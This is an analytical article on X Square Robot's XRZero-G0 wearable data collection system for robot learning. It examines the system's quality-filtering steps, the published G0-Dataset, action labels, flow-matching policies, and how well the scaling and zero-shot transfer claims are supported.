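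This is a demanding test of the recorded movement because the robot can't correct for any error. Somebody has to put the towel where it was in the recording, and if the recorded position is two centimetres off, the gripper may miss it. A success shows that the robot can make the movement and that the recorded positions and gripper openings are accurate enough for the task.

Playback doesn't show that a policy trained on the recording will succeed. A policy has to choose its movements from images, with the towel in a new place, and recover from its own small mistakes. Playback doesn't use the images. If the video ran one frame late, the robot would still fold the towel, but a policy would learn from mismatched images and movements.

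Wang and colleagues write that playing back a sample of recordings on a robot ensures the rest of the dataset is "fundamentally executable". That claim is too strong for a test on a sample, and they don't give the sample's size. If 14% of a task's recordings were faulty, a robot playing back 20 chosen at random would still complete all 20 about one time in twenty. Playback is better at finding a fault that affects every recording, such as a badly calibrated gripper.

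It is also unclear what happens to a batch if the robot fails the task. Leiphone's reporter writes that a batch enters the dataset only if the robot completes the task, but Wang and colleagues don't describe such a rule.

A failed playback doesn't always mean that the recording is bad. In *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026), researchers replayed four sets of 30 recorded demonstrations in a simulator. Between two and seven in each set failed, although the researchers had decoded the movements correctly.

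Yin and colleagues found that inverse kinematics (IK) tests and playback can give different results. An iPhone attached to their hand-held gripper displays a virtual robot arm and vibrates when a movement breaks one of the arm's limits. For each of two tasks, they recorded ten demonstrations with these warnings and ten without, then played each one back once on a real arm.

| Task | Successful playbacks without warnings | Successful playbacks with warnings |
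|---|---|---|
| Placing a block in a bin | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tossing a block into a bin | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In the placing task without warnings, an average of 83% of the frames in a recording broke at least one limit, yet the robot completed the task in eight of the ten playbacks. A strict frame-by-frame filter would have discarded most of that data. The robot may have succeeded partly because Yin and colleagues started each playback from the arm's current position, which didn't have to match where the virtual arm was during recording. They also capped the robot's speed, so it could have carried out some overly fast movements more slowly. Slowing down doesn't help with tossing, where the block needs speed to reach the bin, which is consistent with that task's much lower success rate.

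The warnings could also raise quality by preventing bad recordings instead of filtering them out. XRZero-G0's wearers already have a headset that could show a virtual robot, but Wang and colleagues don't describe using it to give such warnings.

A developer can test every recording in simulation. Simple AI's engineers replay each one on a simulated robot and discard those the robot can't follow. This mainly tests the robot's movement. Playback on a real robot also shows whether the task succeeds, such as whether a towel ends up folded.

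Wang and colleagues report replaying XRZero-G0 recordings on two of their own robots. The CX001 has many joints and is built for dexterity, while the EX001 carries heavier loads and reaches further. They say both robots reproduced the recorded movements "one-to-one". Their report is less informative than FeasibleCap's small table because they don't give the number of recordings, a success rate or a measurement of how far the robots strayed from the recorded paths.

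The researchers also conclude that the replays prove robot-free data is "functionally equivalent" to teleoperated data. That doesn't follow, and it conflicts with their reason for adding real-robot episodes, which is that robot-free data lacks a robot's friction and motor delays.

### Cutting and labelling

A long recording may contain several actions in a row, such as picking up a towel, folding it twice and putting it on a shelf. The last step cuts such a recording into sub-tasks and labels each piece with a description of the objects and the important frames. A VLA needs these labels because it learns to connect instructions with movements.

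As Wang and colleagues describe it, this step doesn't reject anything, unlike the earlier ones, but it can introduce errors. If the cut comes two seconds late, the piece labelled "pick up the towel" also contains the start of the first fold, and a policy may learn to begin folding when asked only to pick the towel up. Wang and colleagues say the labelling is automated but report no error rate for it.

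In the July launch text for its QUANXTA Zero line, X Square Robot says that AI models divide and label the recordings, and that people review only the labels the software doesn't rate as reliable. The company also says that the system removes failed attempts. That would fill an important gap, because none of the paper's four steps includes checking every recording to see whether the person completed the task. It isn't clear whether the data in the paper went through this newer system.

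X Square Robot's June announcement lists a check that the paper's method section doesn't mention, "multi-view geometric consistency", which the company says suppresses mismatches between images and movements. The company doesn't explain how it works. One way would be to use the recorded positions to calculate where each gripper should appear in the head camera's picture, then compare that with where it does appear. This could catch video that lags behind the recorded positions or a badly aligned camera, which the other steps would probably miss.

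### What the 85% validity rate means

Wang and colleagues report a validity rate of 85% but describe it in different ways. The summary gives "85%", the description of the method gives "up to 85%", and the conclusion gives an 85% "deterministic spatial validity rate". X Square Robot's announcement gives around 85% "under controlled experimental settings", and Leiphone's article gives more than 85%. "Up to" suggests that 85% was the best result from several batches or tasks, in which case the average would be lower. "Spatial" suggests that the figure may cover only the IK test.

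They also don't say what it is a percentage of. The image filter removes frames, the IK test removes segments and playback judges whole recordings. Suppose that each recording has ten segments and that 15% of all segments fail. The validity rate by segment is 85%. If the bad segments are scattered at random, however, the share of recordings with no bad segment is only

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20, or 20%.

If all the bad segments belong to the same few recordings, 85% of the recordings are clean.

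The single figure for XRZero-G0 is also not broken down by step, so readers can't tell whether most of the loss comes from blur, joint limits or something else. Wearers can learn to move more slowly, but if the robot's reach causes most of the rejections, much of the same data might be usable with a different robot. *Imitating What Works* (2026), which uses simulation to filter movements taken from human videos, distinguishes two reasons for rejecting a movement, that the software estimated it wrongly or that the robot can't perform it. XRZero-G0's figure could include any mixture of the two.

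Simple AI's figure is easier to interpret. The company's software successfully reconstructs the movement in 98% of recordings, and 98% of those pass the simulated replay. That leaves

0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.96, or 96% of the recordings.

Even this is not directly comparable with XRZero-G0's 85%. Simple AI's device helps filter out bad takes during recording, so the calculation may not include some of them.

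The 100% that Wang and colleagues attribute to exUMI is based on a different definition of "usable". A recording counts if the system obtained the gripper's path and opening, even if a robot couldn't follow that path. In *exUMI*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025) replaced UMI's visual SLAM with a Quest 3 headset and controller, and used a magnetic sensor instead of printed markers to measure the gripper's opening. They report that their software could then process nearly 100% of recordings, compared with less than 60% for the original UMI.

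XRZero-G0 tracks its grippers in much the same way, so it might also score close to 100% on that measure. Its 85% may be lower only because its checks are stricter. A developer could raise the rate by loosening the checks, without improving the data.

Usable recordings don't guarantee a good policy. Xu and colleagues trained camera-only policies on their data for nine tasks and tested each 20 times. Success ranged from 20% for unscrewing a bottle cap to 85% for picking up a cube. The tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and several need a sense of touch, so the recordings may not be the cause of the low scores.

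### Whether filtering improves the policy

Wang and colleagues argue that unchecked recordings make policies worse, but they don't test this. To do so, they would need to train the same policy separately on the raw recordings, on the checked ones, and on a random selection of raw recordings as large as the checked set. The random selection is needed because the amount of data also affects the result. If 425 of 500 recordings passed, for instance, the fair comparison would be with 425 chosen at random from all 500.

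Other groups have found that filtering can help a great deal. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025), Chen, Lessing and colleagues trained a policy on all their demonstrations, then used its successes and failures at the task to train a classifier that picked out unreliable demonstrations. A policy trained without those had a success rate 15 to 35 percentage points higher. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which people taught a robot arm to open a microwave. The researchers adapted π0.5, one of the policies in the XRZero-G0 experiments, to each person's demonstrations. It did better with the best 60% of a person's demonstrations than with all of them, in tests of 20 attempts each.

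These studies mostly concern clumsy or unreliable demonstrations. A robot may still be able to repeat these, so XRZero-G0's IK test would not remove them. *SCIZOR* (2025) is a closer parallel to the thinning of motionless frames, because it removes both poor and repetitive actions from within recordings. It improved performance by an average of 15.4% across several benchmarks, though that figure combines the effects of both kinds of removal.

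A poor filter can also lower a policy's success rate. In *Quality over Quantity* (2026), a policy trained on the best-scoring half of the demonstrations succeeded in 93.3% of attempts, well above one trained on all of them. A policy for picking up a banana and putting it down succeeded only 20% of the time when a rival method chose the demonstrations. The researchers note that shrinking the training set can itself lower success. One way to avoid this loss is to keep doubtful recordings but give them less influence. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) does this by scoring how well the robot could perform each demonstrated movement.

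Yang and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence for XRZero-G0, because they tested physical checks on recordings from hand-held grippers. They found that a large share of the raw recordings could not be replayed faithfully on their target robots. They then trained policies on groups of recordings with different scores, and policies trained on higher-scoring recordings generally performed better on the robot. XRZero-G0's IK test is therefore probably worth having. But their score also penalises sudden jumps and poor tracking by the simulated robot, so the results don't isolate the contribution of joint limits, singularities and self-collisions.

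## What is in the published dataset, code and hardware designs

The recordings that pass these checks make up the G0-Dataset. Wang and colleagues report that it contains more than 2,000 hours of data and covers 3,000 distinct tasks. By June 2026, X Square Robot seems to have put only part of it online.

### What the recordings contain

Each episode contains three videos, the 6-DoF paths of both grippers and a written instruction. Longer recordings also have sub-task labels. At 30 frames a second, 2,000 hours comes to 216 million time steps, each with three images. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of episodes, but if a typical one lasts 40 seconds, like the medium tasks in their speed test, there are about 180,000.

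X Square Robot's list of recorded data leaves out how far each gripper is open. A robot can't repeat a grasp without that information, and the company's robots did repeat the recordings, so the system must capture it, perhaps through a button on the VR controller. Anyone rebuilding the grippers needs to know how the system measures the opening.

They also don't say how many homes, offices or other places the recordings come from. The number of places may matter as much as the total hours for a policy that has to work somewhere new, as UMI's cup experiment suggested. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives this number for other datasets, including 93 environments for DexWild, which combines human-hand and robot demonstrations. Wang and colleagues write of "complex, unstructured environments", but their plans include moving away from "static tabletop manipulation", so much of the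 dataset probably shows people working at tables.

### How the hours divide among the tasks

Two thousand hours over 3,000 tasks is an average of 40 minutes per task, or 60 episodes of 40 seconds. Most tasks have far less. Wang and colleagues describe a "long-tail" distribution, in which a few common tasks, such as folding towels, clearing desks and organising objects, make up much of the total, while thousands of specialised tasks appear rarely. They illustrate this with a word cloud but don't give the hours for any task.

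A made-up but typical distribution shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that the second most common task gets half as much time as the first, the third gets a third as much, and so on down to the 3,000th. The fractions 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/3,000 add up to about 8.58, so the most common task gets

2,000 h / 8.58 ≈ 233 hours.

The ten most common tasks account for about 680 hours, a third of the dataset. The median task, ranked 1,500th, has about nine minutes of data, or 14 episodes.

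Fourteen episodes are probably too few to train a policy for that task alone; Wang and colleagues used up to 2,000 in their flower-arranging experiment. The rare tasks are more useful for pre-training, in which a model learns from many tasks before developers adapt it to one. Simple AI's *HiFi-UMI* reports that a model pre-trained on 4,000 hours of varied gripper recordings did better with 800 episodes of new tasks than a model without that pre-training did with four times as many. This supports building a broad dataset, although 800 episodes is still far more than 14.

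The figure of 3,000 tasks also depends on what counts as a separate task, which Wang and colleagues don't define. For example, folding a towel and then putting it on a shelf could count as the same task as just folding it, or as a different one.

### What was on Hugging Face

X Square Robot distributes the data as XRZero-G0-3K on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. The uploader's profile shows an upload date of about 16 May 2026. Junming Wang, a research engineer at the company, announced the dataset on a personal homepage on 30 May, and the company linked to it in an announcement on 10 June.

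On 21 May, the page for X Square Robot's *XRZero-G0-3K* listed 10,726 rows and a total size of 34 gigabytes. The preview had a single column, "video", with values from 2.7 to 104, which are presumably clip lengths in seconds. Even if every clip had the maximum length, the total would be only

10,726 × 104 s ≈ 1.1 million seconds, or about 310 hours.

At 34 gigabytes, the published data is also too small to contain the full dataset. Two thousand hours of video from three cameras contains 648 million images, which leaves about 52 bytes for each. No video compression can produce usable images at that size.

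So the upload in May held less than a sixth of the stated hours. Two reports from June suggest that it was still incomplete when the company announced the release. 中金在线's *“具身数据采集难”成行业瓶颈，自变量开源数据采集方案XRZero-G0，数据成本降至原有1/20* (2026), which reads like a company press text, calls the Hugging Face data the "first batch". A Russian news item, *X Square Robot открыла XRZero-G0* (2026), describes the data as only part of the dataset. Neither report gives a size. But X Square Robot's English announcement presents the whole G0-Dataset as publicly available and links to the same page. The company may have added more files since May.

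It is also unclear whether the upload included the gripper paths. Hugging Face labelled the data as "Video" only, but it generates its previews automatically, and the paths could be in files that the preview doesn't display. If the paths are missing, a developer would have to estimate the movements from the pictures, as with video of bare hands. The 10,726 videos also can't all belong to complete sets of three separate camera views, because the total isn't divisible by three. Some views may be missing, or each video may combine several.

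In May the G0 data had no dataset card, the page where a publisher normally explains the file format, the measurements and the terms of use. Even with the gripper paths, a developer would need to know which axis points up and whether a position refers to the VR controller or the gripper's tip, because a wrong guess would put every grasp in the wrong place.

The page also showed no licence. X Square Robot invites "researchers and developers worldwide" to use the data, so it is unlikely to object to an academic experiment, but a company would need clearer permission to train a commercial product on the recordings.

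### The code and the gripper designs

Help Net Security reports that the XRZero-G0 code is on GitHub under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice. The Russian item gives the same licence but cites Help Net Security, so it isn't a second confirmation. A licence for code on GitHub doesn't automatically cover data on another site.

X Square Robot says it provides "hardware designs, automated inspection pipelines, training methodologies, and high-quality datasets". None of the press coverage lists the files in the repository, and the company's wording is broad. "Hardware designs" could mean files ready for a 3D printer or a general description of the grippers, and "training methodologies" could mean working scripts or only the method described in the paper.

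The paper alone isn't enough to rebuild the system, although 中金在线 refers developers to it for the hardware, the checks and the training recipe. Wang and colleagues give no gripper dimensions, parts list or assembly instructions. They mention a "predefined threshold" for motionless frames without giving its value, and they don't report settings such as the learning rate or the number of training steps.

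Some of the training software is available separately in another X Square Robot GitHub repository, wall-x. According to SourcePulse's *wall-x*, it holds code for training and running the company's WALL models. Trendshift's *X-Square-Robot/wall-x* lists it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also permits commercial use. In September 2025, X Square Robot offered two versions of Wall-OSS for download, "fast" and "flow". Wang and colleagues refer only to "Wall-OSS", so a laboratory repeating their experiments would have to find out which version they used. X Square Robot calls the newer WALL-OSS-0.5 "fully open-source", but it came out six weeks after the paper.

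Neither the paper nor the announcement offers the real-robot episodes from the experiments or the policies trained on them. The G0-Dataset contains only robot-free data, so even the complete version would not include the 50 real-robot episodes in the 10:1 mix.

### Whether the data include touch and sound

X Square Robot's June announcement describes the G0-Dataset as "spanning vision, tactile, and audio modalities". In Wang and colleagues' comparison table, XRZero-G0 is the only one of twelve systems with a tick for all three.

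The XRZero-G0 paper describes no touch sensor or microphone in the hardware, and it lists images, instructions and gripper paths as the training data for policies. A heading under future work includes "Tactile Integration", but the text below it discusses only lighter computers. In July, X Square Robot said its newer Zero-G1 device records "visual, tactile and audio data". The same text doesn't mention touch or sound for the Zero-G0.

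Sound would be easy to add, because VR headsets usually have microphones and video files can include audio. Touch would require sensors in the gripper's fingers, since what the wearer feels through the gripper isn't recorded.

The ticks may be there because, according to the table's caption, the system can "natively handle" touch and sound. This could mean that its software accepts such data if someone adds the sensors, but that would not justify the announcement's claim about the dataset itself.

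The dataset's size is another reason to doubt that it has touch readings throughout. In June 2026 Ohkawa and colleagues compared YUBI with earlier gripper datasets and found that every one with touch, sound, 3D sensing or a many-fingered hand had fewer than 10,000 demonstrations. They blame fragile touch pads and expensive sensors, among other things. If all 2,000 hours of the G0-Dataset had touch readings, it would probably have been more than ten times as large as any of these, and Wang and colleagues would have had good reason to describe the sensors. The dataset most likely has little or no touch data. A published sample file with touch readings would settle the question.

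Developers who need touch data can look into *TacClaw-Infinity* (October 2026), which presents a larger dataset of more than 10,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers with touch sensors.

### Size compared with other robot-free datasets

A common point of comparison is FastUMI-100K, a collection of household demonstrations made with the FastUMI device. Ohkawa and colleagues called it the largest UMI-style dataset in the literature, although in April Wang and colleagues had already reported more than three times as many hours of data.

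| Dataset | Hours | Episodes | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastUMI-100K | 600 | 92,800 | 32 |
| G0-Dataset, as reported | more than 2,000 | not stated | 3,000 |
| G0 data online on 21 May | at most about 310 | 10,726 videos | not stated |
| TacClaw-Infinity | more than 10,000 | more than 1 million | more than 1,000 |
| YUBI | 54,560 | 25.5 million | 1,300 |

The figures for FastUMI-100K come from Ohkawa and colleagues. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, also gives 32 tasks and lists the recordings as single-arm, but *Physical AI*, whose figures date from October 2026, gives 54 tasks and includes two-armed recordings. The sources may be describing different versions of the dataset or counting in different ways.

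Episode counts are also hard to compare because episode lengths differ. YUBI's episodes average about eight seconds and FastUMI-100K's about 23, so a YUBI episode may cover only one step of a longer job. Hours are easier to compare. In hours, the full G0-Dataset is larger than FastUMI-100K but less than 4% of the size of YUBI. The G0-Dataset's task count of 3,000 is the highest in the table, though many of those tasks may have only a few minutes of data.

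The amount of data released can also be much smaller than the amount collected. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* makes this point about PrimeBot, a household dataset with about 1,000 hours of gripper recordings, which its makers are releasing in stages. It also lists AIRoA-0, a dataset of YUBI recordings, at 16,151 hours, about 30% of what Ohkawa and colleagues report collecting. The same caution applies to the G0-Dataset. The part online in May had at most about half as many hours as FastUMI-100K.

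### What another laboratory would need

A laboratory could buy the headset, which is an ordinary commercial product. It would have to build the grippers from X Square Robot's designs, if these are detailed enough, or obtain a Zero-G0 from the company. Its robot would also need matching grippers and cameras.

Most laboratories would use a different arm from X Square Robot's, so they would have to repeat the IK test before training on the G0-Dataset. Their arm might fail on segments that passed the original test.

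The missing real-robot episodes are less of an obstacle than they seem. Episodes from the CX001 would not teach a policy about the friction and motor delays of another arm, so a laboratory would have to record its own in any case. Wang and colleagues compare their mixes with a set of 500 teleoperated episodes. At 75 seconds each, their average for a medium task with leader arms, 500 episodes take

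500 × 75 s = 37,500 s, or about 10.4 hours,

plus the time for resetting objects and for failed attempts. A university group could do that for one task in a week or two, record 500 robot-free episodes of the same task, and run its own test of the 10:1 mix. It wouldn't need the G0-Dataset at all. It would need working grippers and a complete training recipe, which makes the contents of the GitHub repository more important for checking the paper's main result than the missing hours of video.

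No outside group appears to have published such a test or reported training a policy on the G0 data. *HiFi-UMI*, by engineers at Simple AI, discusses the XRZero-G0 paper, but as a competing design. The Hugging Face page recorded 307 downloads in the month to 21 May, before the company had announced the release, but this doesn't show whether anyone trained a robot with the files.

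## Training a robot on robot-free data alone

Training software cuts each recording into short examples. The input of each example is the information the policy will have at one moment: the three camera images, the written instruction and, for many models, the current state of the arms. The output is the wearer's next stretch of hand movement, which developers call an action chunk. WALL-OSS-0.5 predicts one second of movement at a time, according to X Square Robot's *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026).

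At 30 frames a second, one second of future movement consists of 30 poses for each gripper, along with how far the gripper is open at each one. A 40-second recording yields 1,170 examples, one for each frame except the last 30, which don't have a full second of movement after them. Neighbouring examples are nearly identical, so the number of episodes is a better measure of how much a policy has to learn from.

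### Describing a movement relative to the gripper

The headset measures positions in a coordinate system tied to the room. If the wearer folds one towel by the window and the next by the door, the same hand movement produces two different sets of coordinates. A policy trained on these coordinates would have to infer from the images where the wearer stood.

UMI's relative poses avoid this problem. Let P be the gripper's current pose and F a future pose, each written as a matrix that combines position and rotation. The label the policy learns to predict is

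P⁻¹F.

Multiplying by the inverse of P converts the future pose from room coordinates to the gripper's own coordinates, so a label might mean "10 centimetres forward, turned 5 degrees to the left".

Now let the wearer make the same movement elsewhere in the room, facing another way. This multiplies every pose from the left by the same matrix G, and the label becomes

(GP)⁻¹(GF) = P⁻¹G⁻¹GF = P⁻¹F.

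G cancels, so the label doesn't depend on where the wearer stood. On the robot, the software multiplies the current pose of the robot's gripper by the predicted label to get a target in the robot's coordinates.

Chi and colleagues compared relative labels with two alternatives on their cup task. The policy with relative labels succeeded in all 20 attempts. With "delta" labels, which describe each step from the one before it, the policy succeeded in 16, because small errors add up. An error of one millimetre per step in the same direction comes to 30 millimetres after 30 steps. With absolute coordinates, the policy succeeded in only 5. Chi and colleagues attributed this to a poor match between the coordinates of the tracking software and those of the robot, and thought that better calibration could close much of the gap. Relative labels need no such calibration, and with them the robot could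 still do the task when someone moved its base during an attempt.

The cancellation applies only to the labels. Wrist-camera images also depend little on where the wearer stands, but XRZero-G0's head-camera images change with the wearer's height and position.

Wang and colleagues don't say whether their labels were absolute or relative, but they probably used relative ones in the April experiments. The best evidence is WALL-OSS-0.5, which X Square Robot released six weeks after the paper and trained partly on XRZero-G0 recordings. It uses positions and rotations relative to the current gripper pose. Wang and colleagues record the grippers' paths in a "unified world coordinate system", which is absolute, but relative labels are easy to compute from absolute poses. The choice of model doesn't show which kind they used either, because HaomingSong, in *Add relative action processor steps*, added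 relative actions to an open version of π0 as an option that is off by default.

### The three models

Wang and colleagues trained existing VLAs on their recordings instead of building a new policy. The oldest of the three is π0, from October 2024. Physical Intelligence built it from PaliGemma, a model trained on images and text, by adding an "action expert", a smaller network of 300 million parameters that produces the movements. The whole model has 3.3 billion parameters, according to *π0* (2024), and can send up to 50 commands a second. In April 2025, the company followed it with *π0.5* (2025), which learned from a wider mixture of robot and web data and was meant to cope better with unfamiliar places.

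*Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues) introduced X Square Robot's own model, Wall-OSS, in September 2025. Wall-OSS builds on Qwen2.5-VL, an image-and-text model of similar size. It can also write out a plan or a sub-task in words before it moves the robot.

Newer models have since overtaken all three. WALL-OSS-0.5 succeeded Wall-OSS, and Physical Intelligence's π0.7 appeared in the same month as the XRZero-G0 paper. In X Square Robot's tests on 15 tasks, WALL-OSS-0.5 averaged 17.5 percentage points more task progress than π0.5 after both had trained on the tasks. A newer model might need fewer episodes, robot-free or not, than the models in the XRZero-G0 experiments.

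"Robot-free data alone" refers only to the data for the new task, because the models had already been trained to move robot arms. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on data from many different robots. Wall-OSS was trained on more than 10,000 hours of data, including public robot datasets and recordings from X Square Robot's own machines. Those machines may have included the CX001 or the EX001, the two robots in the XRZero-G0 experiments.

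An experiment by Zhai and colleagues gives some idea of how much this earlier training helps. They trained several models on 500 demonstrations of placing a cup on a plate. Wall-OSS and π0 succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, while Diffusion Policy, a smaller model trained from scratch, succeeded in less than 20%. The gap may overstate the benefit of pre-training, because Diffusion Policy never failed in the laboratory on Chi and colleagues' cup task, despite having no robot data at any stage. But Zhai and colleagues' task was harder because it included upside-down cups and misplaced plates.

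### How flow matching generates a movement

A network that learns to predict one best movement can fail when a task has two good solutions, because it may average them. In UMI's cup task, the handle sometimes pointed straight away from the robot, so turning the cup clockwise was as good as turning it anticlockwise. Averaging the two movements would leave the cup unturned.

Flow matching, the method in π0, gets around this by starting from random numbers and gradually turning them into a movement. Let A be an action chunk from a recording, written as a list of numbers, and let ε be an equally long list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. During training, the software picks a value τ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

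x = τA + (1 − τ)ε.

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. As τ increases, x travels in a straight line from one to the other with the constant velocity A − ε. The network receives x, τ and the observation o, which consists of the images, the instruction and the state of the arms. It learns to predict the velocity by minimising

L = E ‖v(x, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²,

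where v is the network's prediction and E means the average over recorded examples, random noise and values of τ.

On the robot, there is no recorded movement to mix in. The software draws new noise, has the network predict a velocity, moves x a small step in that direction and repeats. *ACG* (2025), a paper on making such movements smoother, gives the rule for each step:

new x = x + δ × v(x, τ, o),

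where δ is the step size. WALL-OSS-0.5 normally takes ten steps, so δ is 0.1.

To see how this avoids averaging, reduce the movement to a single number, with +1 for a clockwise turn and −1 for an anticlockwise one, and suppose that both are equally common in the recordings. Halfway through, at τ = 0.5, say x has reached 0.4. That value fits a clockwise turn mixed with noise of −0.2, or an anticlockwise turn mixed with noise of 1.8. Noise as large as 1.8 is rare, so the clockwise turn is about five times as likely. A well-trained network predicts the average velocity over the two cases:

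0.83 × (1 + 0.2) + 0.17 × (−1 − 1.8) ≈ 0.5.

This is positive, so x moves towards +1, which makes the clockwise turn even more likely at the next step. Some other starting noise would have led to −1, but in both cases the robot turns in a single direction.

Zhai and colleagues use the same objective for Wall-OSS, with the noise and the movement at opposite ends of the time scale. The method is still common in newer models, such as *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) describes a variant that starts from the robot's most recent movements instead of noise, because starting from noise makes such models take a lot of compute to train and respond slowly.

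### Grasping a grape, an eggplant and a banana

In their simplest test, Wang and colleagues trained π0 and Wall-OSS to grasp a grape, an eggplant and a banana, using between 300 and 500 robot-free episodes. Both models' success rates rose with the number of episodes. With 500 episodes, Wall-OSS succeeded in 75% of attempts with the eggplant and the banana. The other results appear only in a chart. Wall-OSS probably did worse on the grape, since the text reports its success rate only for the other two objects. The text gives no result for π0.5 in these tests.

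Simple tasks averaged 15 seconds per episode in the speed test. At that rate, recording 500 episodes takes about two hours, plus the time to reset the objects. Someone without a robot could therefore collect enough data in an afternoon to train one to pick up a banana three times in four, which is useful but modest by 2026 standards.

In a later experiment, a Wall-OSS policy trained on 500 teleoperated episodes of "Picking Bananas" also reached 75%. If this was the same task as "Grasp Banana", robot-free data alone did as well on it as all-robot data. Wang and colleagues don't make this comparison or say whether the set-ups matched.

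They also don't report how many attempts each percentage is based on, or who judged them. Zhai and colleagues, at the same company, had been more careful. Outside evaluators scored their robots, following a written protocol and without knowing which version of the model they were testing.

### Whether the results show a scaling law

Wang and colleagues present the grasping results under the heading "Scaling Laws in Foundational Tasks" and describe the improvement as linear. A scaling law is a formula that predicts performance from the amount of data or computing power. Researchers fitted the best-known scaling laws, those for language models, over several orders of magnitude, while the increase from 300 to 500 episodes here is a factor of 1.67.

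Over such a narrow range, very different formulas fit equally well. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of attempts after 300 episodes and 75% after 500. A straight line through these two points predicts 100% success at 833 episodes and more than 100% beyond that. A power law, in which the failure rate shrinks by the same factor each time the data doubles, predicts 84% at 833. At 400 episodes, however, the line gives 67.5% and the power law 69.3%, a difference that would take thousands of attempts to detect.

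A rise between two training sets can also be partly luck. X Square Robot tested WALL-OSS-0.5 at six points during its training, with ten attempts per task each time. On five tasks held out of the training data, average progress rose from 24% to 41%, fell to 35% and then rose to 54%. Anyone who had tested only the second and fourth versions would have concluded that more training made the robot worse, although these versions differed in length of training rather than amount of data.

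The grasping tests support only the claim that 500 robot-free episodes worked better than 300. To find a law relating performance to the amount of data, Wang and colleagues would need to train on more amounts of data for one task, for example doubling from 50 episodes to 3,200. They should also test the model with no episodes, to show how much of the success came from its earlier training.

### Arranging flowers at two heights

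The harder test was a two-armed flower-arranging task, with models trained on up to 2,000 robot-free episodes. Trained on all 2,000, Wall-OSS succeeded in 70% of attempts with the robot at a height of 0.40 metres and 60% at 0.45 metres, which Wang and colleagues describe as unseen. The text again gives no success rates for π0 or for smaller amounts of data.

This is the best evidence in the paper that robot-free episodes can teach a robot a long task without any teleoperation of that task. It took a lot of them, however. At 70 seconds each, the average for a hard task in the speed test, 2,000 episodes come to

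2,000 × 70 s = 140,000 s, or about 39 hours.

On "Inserting Flower into Vase", a Wall-OSS policy trained on 500 teleoperated episodes succeeded in 50% of attempts. Recording those episodes would take about 17 hours at 120 seconds each. If the tasks are comparable, the robot-free policy did better, but its training data took more than twice as long to record.

Earlier training may also have helped here. WALL-OSS-0.5, a later model, got an average of 51% of the way through a flower-arranging task before anyone fine-tuned it. This shows that pre-training alone can get a model partway through a task, but the score gives credit for partial success, so it isn't comparable with the 70%.

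Wang and colleagues also write that Wall-OSS shows "robust convergence" as the data grows. They base this on curves of a running average, which averages each result with the earlier ones. This smooths out variation, so a steady curve is weak evidence that the results themselves were steady.

The researchers draw their broadest conclusion from the change of height, which they say confirms that enough robot-free data gives a policy "true 3D spatial robustness" and overcomes the tendency of teleoperated policies to work only in the position where their data was recorded. The reasoning is sensible. A robot bolted to a table always films from the same place, whereas people wearing a backpack differ in height, lean forward and shift their feet, so the policy has to learn from varied views.

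But five centimetres is a small change. From a camera 60 centimetres away, it alters the viewing angle by about 5 degrees. Two wearers can easily differ in height by 20 centimetres, so the training data may well have included views from both robot heights. The paper also doesn't explain why only 0.45 metres counts as unseen, when none of the 2,000 episodes included a robot at any height. Perhaps the wearers worked at a table that corresponded to the 0.40-metre setting.

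Relative labels make the test of raising the robot by five centimetres easier, because the movement from just above the vase into the vase stays the same. With absolute coordinates, the correct target for every grasp would change, and a policy that still succeeded 60% of the time would have adapted well.

Wang and colleagues report no test of a policy trained on teleoperation data at both heights, so there is no evidence that robot-free data helped the policy cope with the change. Leiphone's reporter writes that a policy from teleoperation fails outright if the table is ten centimetres higher, but the paper contains no such experiment. X Square Robot's announcement extends the claim to varying "robot poses, table heights, and viewpoints", but the paper measures only the change in table height. Success fell from 70% to 60%, a difference of one attempt if there were ten at each height.

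UMI's tests in the café and at the water fountain were much harder, because the surroundings and some of the cups were new to the policy. A comparable test of XRZero-G0 would move the robot up, down and sideways by tens of centimetres in rooms where nobody had collected data.

### What "zero-shot transfer" refers to

In robotics, zero-shot transfer usually means that a policy works on a robot, in a place or on a task for which it had no training data. A claim of zero-shot transfer is clear only if it specifies which of these was new. When Chi and colleagues ran their cup policy on a second make of arm, the robot was new but the task was not. When X Square Robot tested WALL-OSS-0.5 without fine-tuning, it counted five of the 17 tasks as unseen because the objects were new and nobody had recorded the same task on that robot. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* calls "unseen" a "relative concept"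 and acknowledges that the public datasets in the training mixture may contain similar tasks.

Wang and colleagues use "zero-shot" inconsistently. Their introduction defines a "zero-shot model" as one trained only on robot-free data. The grasping and flower-arranging policies meet that definition, since no robot had recorded those tasks for them. But under the title "Zero-Shot Cross-Embodiment Execution", the paper shows picture sequences of the CX001 and the EX001 doing four tasks with policies that, according to the caption, came from the 1:1 mix. Those policies had therefore trained on 500 real-robot episodes as well as 500 robot-free ones.

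The paper doesn't name the robot used to collect the 500 real-robot episodes, so it's unclear whether those runs show transfer to a new robot. If the episodes came from only one of the two robots, the CX001 or the EX001, then only the runs on the other count as transfer. If they came from both, none of the runs do. If they came from a third robot, the runs on both count. In every case, the pictures show only that the policies completed some attempts, because the paper gives no success rate for the CX001 or the EX001.

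The accompanying text adds to the confusion by crediting the runs to extensive robot-free data with "sparse physical anchoring", meaning a few real-robot episodes. That would fit the 10:1 mix, but in the 1:1 mix half the episodes come from a real robot.

Half of the mixed data is real-robot data, so Leiphone's reporter was wrong to make the stronger claim that policies trained on it ran on both robots without any real-robot training data. The reporter also wrote that the policies succeeded at arranging flowers, folding towels and packing sausages. X Square Robot's own announcement is closer to the paper because it states that the policies were trained on mixed data, but it also claims that they transferred to "unseen robot platforms", which the paper doesn't establish.

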